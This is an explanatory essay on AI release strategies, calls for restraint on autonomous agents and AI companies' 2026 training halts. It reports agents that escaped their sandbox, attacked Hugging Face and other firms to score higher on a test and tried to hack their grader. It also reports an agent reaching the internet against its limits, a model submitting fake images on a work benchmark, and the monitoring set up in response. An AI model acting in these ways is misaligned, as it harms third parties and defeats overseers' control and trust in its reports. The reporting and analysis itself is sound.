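In February 2023 Meta shared LLaMA, a family of models with up to 65 billion parameters, only with researchers whose applications it approved. It gave them the weights, which are the models' trained parameters, and about a week later somebody posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan. Meta asked websites to take down copies, but it could not retrieve those people had already downloaded. Stability AI had earlier planned to offer its image generator, Stable Diffusion, first as a hosted service, but the weights leaked after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

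Leaks of this kind are likely because every approved person has a complete copy of the weights. If a company approves a thousand people, and each independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking the weights, the probability of at least one leak is 63%.

In July 2023 Meta stopped trying to select its users and let almost anyone download Llama 2, for business as well as research. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, which performed about as well on many reasoning tests as the best model OpenAI then sold. In August 2025 OpenAI released open-weight language models, its first since GPT-2.

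### Defenders first in 2026

Selective release returned in April 2026 with a much stronger argument behind it. Anthropic had trained a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had coauthored the GPT-2 announcement at OpenAI. *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that Anthropic would give the model to eleven large organizations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 others that maintained important software, so they could look for flaws in their own systems before attackers had a comparable tool. Anthropic set no date for a general release of such models, saying it first needed safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs.

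| Model | Who got it first | What the public got |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | About 50 organizations, from April 7 | Nothing until June 9, then Claude Fable 5, a comparable model with safeguards |
| GPT-5.4-Cyber (OpenAI) | Vetted security specialists, from April 14 | Ordinary GPT-5.4 |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber (OpenAI) | Defenders of critical infrastructure, from May 7 | Ordinary GPT-5.5, about two weeks earlier |
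| Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | Project Glasswing members, from June 9 | Claude Fable 5, the same model with safeguards, on the same day |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Selected organizations, from September 3 | The model without its strongest cyber capabilities, promised within days |

Only the limits on Mythos Preview kept a new level of general capability from the public for long, and they lasted nine weeks. Most of the other limits applied to versions with fewer safeguards. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) says the company trained the Cyber version mainly to refuse less, and did not expect it to be much more capable than the model already on sale. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that Astra's limits followed a delay for extra safety tests.

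Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that Anthropic had estimated another company would need six to 18 months to release a model with cyber skills similar to Mythos Preview's. OpenAI released one, GPT-5.5, in just over two weeks. The UK's AI Security Institute had both models attempt a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. Mythos Preview completed it in three of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in two.

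Anthropic kept some of its lead. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the attack in six of ten attempts, against three for GPT-5.5, and solved a second simulation that no model had solved before. The defenders' head start survived the first month partly because OpenAI also chose to restrict this capability, putting safeguards on the public version of GPT-5.5.

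### What defenders did with the time

Software flaws can be patched, so by Shevlane and Dafoe's test a delay should have been worth more here than with GPT-2, and to some extent it was. Anthropic wrote in a May 22 progress report, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), that it and its partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

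Volunteers who maintain free software could not keep up with Anthropic's reports of flaws. They had patched 75 of the about 530 serious flaws it had reported to them. Some of the reports were recent, and a serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average, but several maintainers said they were overwhelmed, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. Giving the model to more defenders would have uncovered more flaws without adding people to fix them.

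Simon Willison, an independent developer who was not among the chosen partners, thought giving them extra time was a reasonable trade-off. OpenAI objected in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that no company should "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and promised access to thousands of people who could prove their identity and purpose. Wider access can help a small hospital, which needs protection as much as a bank does, but it also makes it more likely that an attacker will pass the checks. OpenAI still kept its most permissive models for a smaller group.

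Whoever chooses the partners also has power over them. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) suggested that a neutral board decide who gets early access, so that outside testers would not fear losing access if they reported something unflattering. Anthropic said an independent body might eventually take over its cybersecurity work, but in 2026 the companies were still choosing the partners, sometimes under government pressure. The White House reportedly urged Anthropic that spring not to widen access to Mythos.

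### Does staged release restrain a capability or only order its arrival?

The staged release of GPT-2 only affected the order in which people got the model. OpenAI gave it to partners before the public, but nobody who wanted a text generator had to wait long for one. Within a year, OpenAI was training far larger models.

The nine weeks of Mythos Preview look similar. The condition for ending them was not very firm, and Anthropic, which wanted to sell the model, decided when it had been met. On May 22 Anthropic wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough for a general release. Eighteen days later it released Fable 5 with safeguards that it called robust enough. It had evidence for the change, since outside testers had spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a general way around the safeguards. But AISI had made progress toward one in a short test, and Anthropic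 judged that complete prevention was probably impossible.

The restrictions on the riskiest uses have lasted longer. When someone asks Fable 5 for help with a cyberattack, a separate program is meant to detect the request and pass it to a weaker model. Anthropic gives the unblocked version only to people it has vetted. Since October 6 it has offered security professionals three levels of access, which looks more like a permanent licensing system than a step toward general release.

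A developer can also withdraw a hosted model. On June 12, three days after the launch, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company shut off both models for everyone because it could not check users' nationality quickly enough. It restored them on July 1, after the government lifted the order. OpenAI could not have withdrawn GPT-2 after its full release in November 2019, nor could Meta have withdrawn LLaMA after the leak.

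All of this depends on the companies keeping the weights on their own computers and on every capable rival imposing similar limits. If a company or a thief published the weights of an equally capable model, anyone with enough computing power, including attackers, could run it without approval and remove its safeguards.

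## What happened to the calls not to build autonomous AI agents?

AI companies built autonomous agents despite the calls not to. Between 2023 and 2025, researchers asked them to pause training stronger models, to keep people in control of agents, to try a kind of AI that does not act, and not to build superintelligence until it is safe. No leading company publicly gave up a product in response. By November 2026, anyone with a paid subscription could use an agent that writes and runs its own code.

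### Five levels of agent

Four researchers at the software company Hugging Face made the call that dealt most directly with agents, in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025). They objected that people used "agent" for everything from a program that answers one prompt to a system that handles a customer's problem over many steps. They proposed a scale based on how much of a program's operation the AI model controls, and illustrated each level with a line of code. The examples below are everyday equivalents.

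| Level | Example | What people still control |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | The model summarizes an email and the program displays the summary | Everything the program does |
| Router | The model decides whether a complaint goes to billing or technical support | What happens in each department |
| Tool call | The model chooses a calendar search and fills in the dates | Which functions the program performs |
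| Multi-step agent | The model searches for flights, compares them and keeps looking until one fits | Which tools exist |
| Fully autonomous agent | The model writes a new program to do what the user asked, then runs it | None of the program's steps |

Mitchell and colleagues want developers not to build fully autonomous agents, which they define as agents that can write and run code "beyond predefined constraints". They set no time limit on this call and no condition for lifting it. They also recommend that developers adopt a clear scale of autonomy, build reliable ways for people to override agents, and find ways to check that agents stay within their limits.

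### Does risk grow with autonomy?

Their main claim is that the more control a user gives an agent, the more can go wrong. To support it, they collected descriptions of agents from product pages, industry surveys, case studies and news reports. They identified fourteen values at stake, such as privacy and efficiency, and considered what happens to each as autonomy increases.

Language models make things up at every level of autonomy, even when they only write text, and more autonomy makes these mistakes more serious. A model that makes one tool call may pick the wrong tool, but a multi-step agent can base its next ten steps on the error. Security changes most at the highest level. Developers decide what code a multi-step agent can use, so they can stop it from contacting outsiders, for example, but an agent that writes new code may create a weakness that no developer foresaw.

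These mechanisms are plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues did not measure accident rates at different levels of autonomy. They also found that some benefits grow with autonomy, since an agent that needs less guidance can be more helpful and save more time, so their conclusion that full autonomy has "no clear benefit" is hard to accept. They would need to show that letting a multi-step agent write its own code adds more danger than usefulness, which probably depends on the job. Their main historical example is a false alarm in 1980, when US computers reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles and people discovered the error by checking other warning systems. This is a strong reason to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons, but it does little to justify forbidding an agent from writing code to tidy a spreadsheet.

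Mitchell and colleagues consider two opposing views. Some people do not distinguish between levels of agent, which Mitchell and colleagues think causes confusion about the risks. Others want full autonomy, arguing that it could offset human mistakes and help scientists understand human intelligence. They also hope that artificial general intelligence, which some expect to be fully autonomous, would help with climate change and hunger and make economies much richer. Mitchell and colleagues reply that even an AI this capable should remain under some human control. They do not answer the objection that has mattered most in other cases, that a rival will build the technology anyway.

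### Where full autonomy begins

Some agents are fully autonomous on their scale but not by their definition. On the scale, an agent is fully autonomous if it creates and runs new code. That includes an ordinary coding assistant that writes a short test and runs it on a sealed-off computer, even if a person approves each command. The definition excludes this assistant because it works within limits that somebody set in advance.

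*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, treats autonomy as a design decision that is separate from capability. It ranks agents from least to most autonomous by whether the user operates the agent, collaborates with it, advises it, approves its actions or only observes. An agent that runs all day unsupervised with only a calculator is more autonomous, though less capable, than one that has many tools but keeps asking for instructions. The same model can therefore be at any level, depending on how it is set up.

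This is mostly right, and it is a problem for a call addressed to developers, because users can undo a developer's restraint. A company may sell an agent that asks permission before every step, but a customer can turn the requests off if the product allows it, or approve hundreds of them without reading.

But a capable agent may get around the limits its developer chose, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026 when they broke into Hugging Face's systems during a security test. An agent's autonomy therefore depends on whether its constraints hold as well as on its settings, and more capable agents need stronger constraints.

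Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025) define full autonomy differently. In *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, they reserve the term for AI that can develop its own objectives and has no responsible human oversight. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) notes that the field has no standard way to classify or measure autonomy. As late as September 2026, *Defining AI Agents* stated that fully autonomous agents were not yet in operation, but it relied on a 2025 source.

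Whether the call would cost companies money depends on which definition of autonomy is used. Customers pay for agents that pursue the customers' goals, so a ban on AI that sets its own goals would exclude little that companies want to sell. The written definition in Mitchell and colleagues' paper would exclude little more, because a company can nearly always point to some constraint on its agent. The paper's scale, taken literally, would exclude coding agents, which are among AI companies' most useful products. Companies could comply with the first two versions while changing almost nothing, and they had a strong commercial reason to ignore the third.

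### Scientist AI as a substitute

Also in February 2025, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed a replacement for agents in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. Yoshua Bengio, of the Université de Montréal, is one of the founders of modern AI. The group worries mainly about the goals that AI systems acquire. They argue that nobody knows how to specify a goal without leaving loopholes, and that a system that behaves well in testing may have learned an unintended goal that happens to produce good behavior there. An agent can pursue almost any goal better if nobody switches it off, so training it to succeed may also train it to resist control.

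Their "Scientist AI" would explain the world without trying to change it. One part would generate theories to account for the data, and another would use them to answer questions, with a probability for each answer. Even a forecast can affect events, as when a prediction about an election changes how people vote. To keep the system from steering events through its forecasts, its operators could ask what would happen in an imagined world where the system did not exist.

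Bengio and colleagues expect such a system to become safer with more computing power, because its training task has a single best solution and more computing power would bring it closer to that solution. They cite experiments suggesting that current models become more prone to deception as developers train them with more computing power.

"Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks: Can Scientist AI Offer a Safer Path?" suggests three uses for Scientist AI: helping human scientists, checking agents' actions, and helping researchers build smarter AI safely. In the second use, it would estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action will cause harm and block the action if that probability is too high. The limit would have to apply to whole plans as well as single steps. If the system blocks only single actions with more than a one in 10,000 chance of serious harm, an agent that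 takes 1,000 actions just under the limit still has nearly a 10% chance of causing serious harm, assuming the risks are independent.

By proposing this use, Bengio and colleagues also concede that companies may build agents regardless. They would prefer that companies didn't, and appeal to the precautionary principle, which recommends caution when a harm could be extreme and nobody knows how likely it is. They cite gain-of-function research as a field that has applied the principle, but that precedent is discouraging because biologists have argued for fifteen years about which experiments the principle rules out.

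Scientist AI has the advantage of giving developers something to build, whereas Mitchell and colleagues mainly ask them to stop at a certain point. But in 2025 it was a research plan, and a company that gave up agents for it would have had nothing comparable to sell. A system that only answers questions can also become part of an agent. A user could ask which plan is most likely to achieve some goal, have another program carry out the first step, and then ask again. Preventing this would require controlling how people use the system, and Mitchell and colleagues' proposal has the same difficulty.

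### The six-month pause that nobody took

Two broader requests would have affected agents by limiting the development of the models that run them. In March 2023, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It called for the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the main developers, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the developers did not agree quickly. Laboratories and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, which outside experts would audit.

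The requested pause was narrower than people often assume. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that it did not cover AI research in general or products already on the market. The letter's signatories did not say how anyone could verify that a laboratory had stopped.

The letter has 31,810 signatures. Bengio, Elon Musk and the Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak signed it. The German broadcaster DW reported that the chief executive of Stability AI and researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, also signed. But most signatories did not train models of this size, and employees of the companies that did could not stop the work on their own.

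No pause followed. Google announced in May 2023 that it was training Gemini, its next large model, and in July Musk announced a new AI company, xAI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in April that his company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but he was describing the company's own schedule, so his statement is poor evidence that the letter had any effect. In September, Max Tegmark, who had organized the letter, told The Guardian (2023) that executives were locked in a "race to the bottom" and that he had never expected them to stop.

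### A prohibition on something nobody has built

The October 2025 statement on superintelligence replaced the fixed period with two conditions, scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. One signatory wrote in Asia Times that it was a call for a global ban, unlike the 2023 call for a temporary pause. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher who also signed, called it "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and said it simply required adequate safety measures. The text supports both readings because it calls for a prohibition on development that could be lifted once the conditions are met.

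AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) reported more than 700 signatories at launch, a total that later passed 134,000. The signatories include the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, five Nobel laureates, the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, and Prince Harry. The Future of Life Institute also released a US poll in which 64% of respondents thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agreed it was safe and controllable, while 5% supported the existing, largely unregulated approach. The poll is some evidence that building superintelligence lacked public support, but the statement does not specify how much support would be enough.

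It is harder to say whether developers have complied with this request than with the earlier one. Nobody has built superintelligence, and the statement does not specify which research counts as developing it, though proposed treaties try to. The companies kept making their models more capable. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) discusses what its agents' progress implies for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems. Many signatories would probably regard this as a route to superintelligence, but OpenAI can continue along it without clearly violating the statement.

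In 2025, researchers made a narrower request that developers keep models' written reasoning readable so that people can monitor it. This request has had somewhat more success, because companies still do this monitoring, but newer models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

### What agents could do by late 2026

The Remote Labor Index, a test made by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, gives a sense of how quickly agents improved after these calls. It consists of 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, animation and data analysis. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news article, a typical project took a human professional 11.5 hours. Human judges compare each agent's work with a professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work.

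The best agent completed 2.5% of the projects in October 2025. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 16.1% by July 2026, partly because the testers added a second agent that checked the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for changes. Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% in November 2026, up from 17.9% for the version released two months earlier (Vonk, 2026, *Claude Fable 5.2 is out*).

Agents also work for much longer without help. In one of Anthropic's examples, an engineer had Fable 5.2 build an operating system from an empty folder, using more than 1,000 subagents that worked for eight days straight. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) adds that the models took 30 hours to turn the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form a computer can check. On the scale Mitchell and colleagues proposed, an agent that writes and runs an operating system's code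 is fully autonomous, even though a person chose the goal.

OpenAI measures how often agents finish work that its own researchers give them. In October 2026, they completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, up from 23% in March. Success rates varied widely by type of task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at about 75% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

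People therefore still do much of the supervising. The Rundown AI, describing an earlier OpenAI report, noted that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed a person to step in. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks at the research organization Epoch AI, and none met its standard for an employee. Checking the work can also be difficult. In one Remote Labor Index project, an OpenAI model submitted fake images of a 3D design, and a judge could tell only by opening the design itself.

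This supervision is weak evidence of restraint. Companies keep people involved largely because agents still make mistakes, so they will have less reason to do so as the agents improve. If one company, such as Anthropic, had refused to sell coding agents, customers could have bought nearly as good ones from a competitor. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on a test of whether software projects would accept an agent's code, compared with 42.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 41.1% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon.

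### Did the calls change minds?

Supporters can reply that nobody should judge an open letter by whether companies obey it within six months. The Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) credits the pause letter with starting the global conversation about AI risk. Two months after the letter, the heads of major AI companies signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI. By 2026, people inside the companies were asking for restraint. More than a thousand of them signed the July letter on pacing, and in September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules.

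The order of events fits this defense, but other causes could have produced the same order. ChatGPT and GPT-4 had already drawn widespread attention to AI before the 2023 letter appeared. Pachocki also had more recent reasons for concern. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reported that OpenAI's agents were producing more than three days of research output for every day of human work. Seeing that at his own company could have worried him even without the letter. The earlier calls may still have made it easier for him to speak, since asking for a slowdown is less damaging to a career after tens of thousands of people have done it. This effect is probably modest, and nobody has measured it.

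Ignored calls can also weaken a norm. Musk signed a request to pause and announced a competing company less than four months later, which suggested to others that signing was not a commitment.

Mitchell and colleagues' paper has influenced how researchers discuss agents. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* cites it and proposes that an outside body certify how autonomously an agent behaves. Mitchell said in an interview for the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Coming Age of Agentic AI* that the field most needed innovation in guardrails, security and ways to handle privacy breaches. Companies have invested in some of these, but not to limit autonomy. Anthropic highlights safeguards for Fable 5.2 that are meant to prevent misuse in cybersecurity and biology, while it advertises the agents' eight days of continuous work as a reason to buy the model.

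## Why did AI companies slow some of their own work in 2026?

AI companies slowed some of their own work in 2026 mainly because their agents had broken into other organizations' computers during tests. OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks in the summer and for about four weeks in the autumn. Anthropic halted some riskier training after smaller incidents, and in November it delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Years of open letters had not brought about such pauses. But both companies kept releasing new models, and outsiders still cannot confirm most of what they stopped.

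### The promise Anthropic withdrew

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a formal commitment to pause. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company had promised to stop training any model that reached a certain level of capability unless it could be certain the model would be safe. Semafor reported that Anthropic replaced this trigger with more flexible responses. One executive told Time that it did not make sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

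The executive had a point, since a pause by one company does not make its rivals' models safer. But a company makes such a promise so that it will stop even when the pressure to continue is strongest, which is usually when competitors are close. Without the trigger, Anthropic could still pause, but only if its leaders chose to at the time.

In June, Anthropic suggested that the world might benefit from slower AI development. It reported that Claude was contributing more than 80% of the company's code, and that the median respondent in a survey of 130 employees estimated producing about four times as much with AI as without it (Quartz, 2026). The company still opposed pausing alone, which it said would only change who led the field. It wanted several well-funded laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions, each able to check that the others had done so.

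The timing invited suspicion because Anthropic had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public only days before, according to Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026). Critics had long accused the company of "doom marketing", or advertising its products by stressing how dangerous they were.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

On July 20, OpenAI discovered that agents it was testing were attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and moved to shut them down. Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (2026) reports that thousands of agents had escaped their sandbox, a closed environment for running untrusted programs, and that hundreds had joined the attack. The agents also hacked at least one other company, Modal Labs. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the attacks as an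 attempt to score higher on a cybersecurity test.

The attack hurt nobody and did little economic damage, but it alarmed researchers because nobody had asked the agents to attack these targets, which were unrelated to their task. Amodei compared the agents to a "fanatically devoted collective" and noted that they had also tried to break into the program that graded their performance. He worried that within six to 12 months, a similar but more skilled swarm could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That forecast is about future models, while the incident itself supports the narrower conclusion that OpenAI could not reliably contain its existing models.

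OpenAI later acknowledged dozens more incidents, some affecting government websites in the United States and Australia. In July, Anthropic disclosed three of its own, which involved models running without their normal cyber safeguards as part of a test. In one case, an outside company had misconfigured the test environment so that the model could reach the internet.

### What the employees asked for

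On July 28, a week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*. It had 1,134 signatories that day (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026) and more than 1,200 by the next afternoon (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). Most signatories worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta, and some for smaller companies such as Thinking Machines.

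The signatories asked only for help in building the means to slow automated AI development, not for an immediate pause, so their employers could easily support the letter. OpenAI endorsed it, saying that AI development might at some point accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it.

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz made the best case for such a limited request in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. He argued that if companies and governments do not prepare in advance, they will either fail to coordinate when they need to or have to use much worse methods. But preparation can become a substitute for slowing down, because nobody said what evidence would show that it was time to slow down.

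The letter did not cause OpenAI's first halt. The company had stopped some of its work immediately after the break-in, before the letter appeared.

### What each company stopped

| Company and date | Work halted | Trigger | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, late July | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Hugging Face break-in | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | The break-in and a new model's hacking ability | No end date given |
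| Anthropic, summer | Some reinforcement learning and cybersecurity tests | Three incidents disclosed in July | Several weeks, longer for some work |
| OpenAI, September | Training and testing of its most capable models | An agent's unauthorized internet access | About four weeks |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | No incident, according to the company | At least six weeks |

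Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and the training process rewards successful attempts. The model often has to run code or use other tools, so this stage carries some of the same risks as using an agent. Pretraining comes earlier, when the model learns from huge amounts of text and other data.

OpenAI first stopped running its frontier models on research computers wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed each type of work before letting it resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, confirms the two-week pause in reinforcement learning and says that the largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI wanted to do smaller runs first to test its safeguards and gather more evidence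 that the models would behave as intended.

By then OpenAI had a second reason for caution. On August 7 it announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it was developing, had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability in its own safety rules. A model at that level could, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face attack.

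OpenAI also started monitoring much more of its research. It had focused on the work it considered riskiest, so some training and testing with tools went unmonitored. Detectors now check a model's internal activity continuously and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they alert staff, who are expected to stop the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

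OpenAI estimates that this monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing as running the monitored models. That is less than a fifth of the company's total computing. If the monitored models accounted for half the computing OpenAI uses to run models, monitoring would add about a tenth to that amount. Unlike a two-week pause, this overhead lasts as long as the monitoring continues.

Anthropic disclosed its own summer slowdown on September 1. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company had stopped outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, briefly stopped its own tests, and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and product teams stopped developing new features. Each reassigned team had to meet security criteria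 before returning to its old work. Most of the reinforcement learning had resumed by the announcement, but some high-risk work was still waiting for manual review or better monitoring.

### OpenAI's second halt

OpenAI's new protections failed within about a month. On September 20, an agent that was supposed to have no internet access found a way to send questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI reported this on September 25 and announced that it was pausing again. The incident did far less harm than the July attack, but it suggested that the company had resumed training in August before it could contain its models.

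The halt covered training, evaluation and tool use for OpenAI's most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). Micah Carroll, a preparedness lead at OpenAI, wrote more broadly that "all inference" for those models had stopped, meaning nobody was running them.

This time OpenAI set a condition for resuming training. It would first confirm that the gap was closed and do further red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find weaknesses. On October 23 it said it had restarted training after tightening security and barring internet access, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The condition was more specific than most in past moratoria, but OpenAI both set it and decided when it was met.

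### A delay without an incident

Anthropic's November delay stands out because the company says no accident prompted it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, Amodei (2026) wrote that Anthropic had postponed pretraining from November until at least January 2027. The company had decided that its next generation of models required better alignment (training that makes models behave as intended) and better protection against theft of their weights.

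Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company three months ahead of its nearest rival could lose half of that lead in a six-week delay. Anthropic may lose much less, because it can use the time and computing power to improve models it has already pretrained.

Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to make future models more capable. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei sees this as a small first step toward a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. If Anthropic kept releasing frontier models two months apart, as it did with Fable 5.2, a 14-day wait would take up almost a quarter of the time between releases. But researchers could keep using the previous model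 while they waited, so their work would slow by much less than a quarter.

Anthropic argued in February that unilateral commitments made little sense, but nine months later it unilaterally delayed its own training. The two decisions are less contradictory than they seem, because the old policy set out in advance when the company would have to stop, whereas Anthropic chose the length of the new delay and can end it whenever it judges that its standards are met. Amodei also wrote that Anthropic would stop building AI if it came to believe that doing so safely was impossible, but he didn't say how it would decide that.

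### Amodei's plan and the response to it

The November steps followed a September 12 essay in which Amodei argued that the whole industry should slow down. His reasons were the Hugging Face incident and signs that AI was speeding up the development of its successors. He had seen little point in pausing when the 2023 letter appeared, because researchers could not learn much about controlling dangerous models from the weak ones that existed then. He now thought that an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the danger.

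Amodei's plan had three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, to check safety practices and report incidents. He compared these evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, including China's. Anthropic committed to the first step, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, reported that the access would be permanent.

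The second step needs government help. Amodei acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products. Without such an agreement, each company benefits if everyone slows down but gains even more if it alone keeps going.

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI responded favorably to the essay. Altman had already said in July that companies might have to pace AI to give society time to adapt. Their agreement mattered because any coordinated slowdown would need their companies, but it didn't commit either of them to a date or a limit.

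Some critics objected to who was making the proposal. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) wrote that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares, and asked whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself at all. Karpf agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, and concluded that Amodei should therefore have less power over the outcome. This is a good argument for legislation, which Amodei also wants, but it leaves open what a company should do before a law exists.

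The White House chose a voluntary approach. On September 29, four days after OpenAI announced its second halt, President Trump hosted technology company heads and published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is his preferred term for AI in general. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the accord, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported that it covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Amodei wrote that it also encouraged steps similar to his embedded evaluators. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, wrote that the terms amounted to telling companies to press ahead, project optimism and police themselves.

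### How much slowing would be enough?

By the end of November, the leaders of both companies were asking for legal limits. Amodei wanted American law to require risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement and some way of pacing frontier development. He opposed any federal law that would broadly prevent states from adding stricter rules. On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. But OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* also calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI", so they were proposing a future limit on capability rather than an immediate slowdown.

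Amodei likewise called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons included the benefits of AI and the danger of authoritarian states building it first.

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, disagreed with Amodei about how long the safety work would take. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small". Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, replied that this would take many years of slower development, far longer than America's lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. The group wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then to negotiate. If the talks failed because China was determined to race, the group would want the United States to resume development as slowly as it could without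 losing.

A delay of a year or two might be feasible without China if Amodei is right about the time needed. If Lifland is right, that delay would help but leave much of the danger in place. Nobody has yet shown how to align a superintelligent system, so there is little direct evidence for either estimate. The companies' halts lasted weeks, which is too short by either estimate.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, criticized a different part of Amodei's reasoning, Anthropic's "race to the top" strategy. Under this strategy, Anthropic leads the industry and shows that careful practices are compatible with success, so that others copy them. Mowshowitz objected that this also encourages others to race toward superintelligence, and that Anthropic's own practices are still far from adequate. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the field, but cites the company's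 record as evidence that the strategy works anyway, including times when it gave up revenue or part of its lead. Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic sometimes makes such sacrifices but notes that at other times it does not.

### Safety or business?

Both companies were preparing to offer shares at reported valuations of around a trillion dollars. Fortune (2026) described them as competing to look the most concerned about safety without slowing so much that customers switched to a better model. A reputation for caution might reassure investors, and calling models dangerously powerful can also advertise how good they are.

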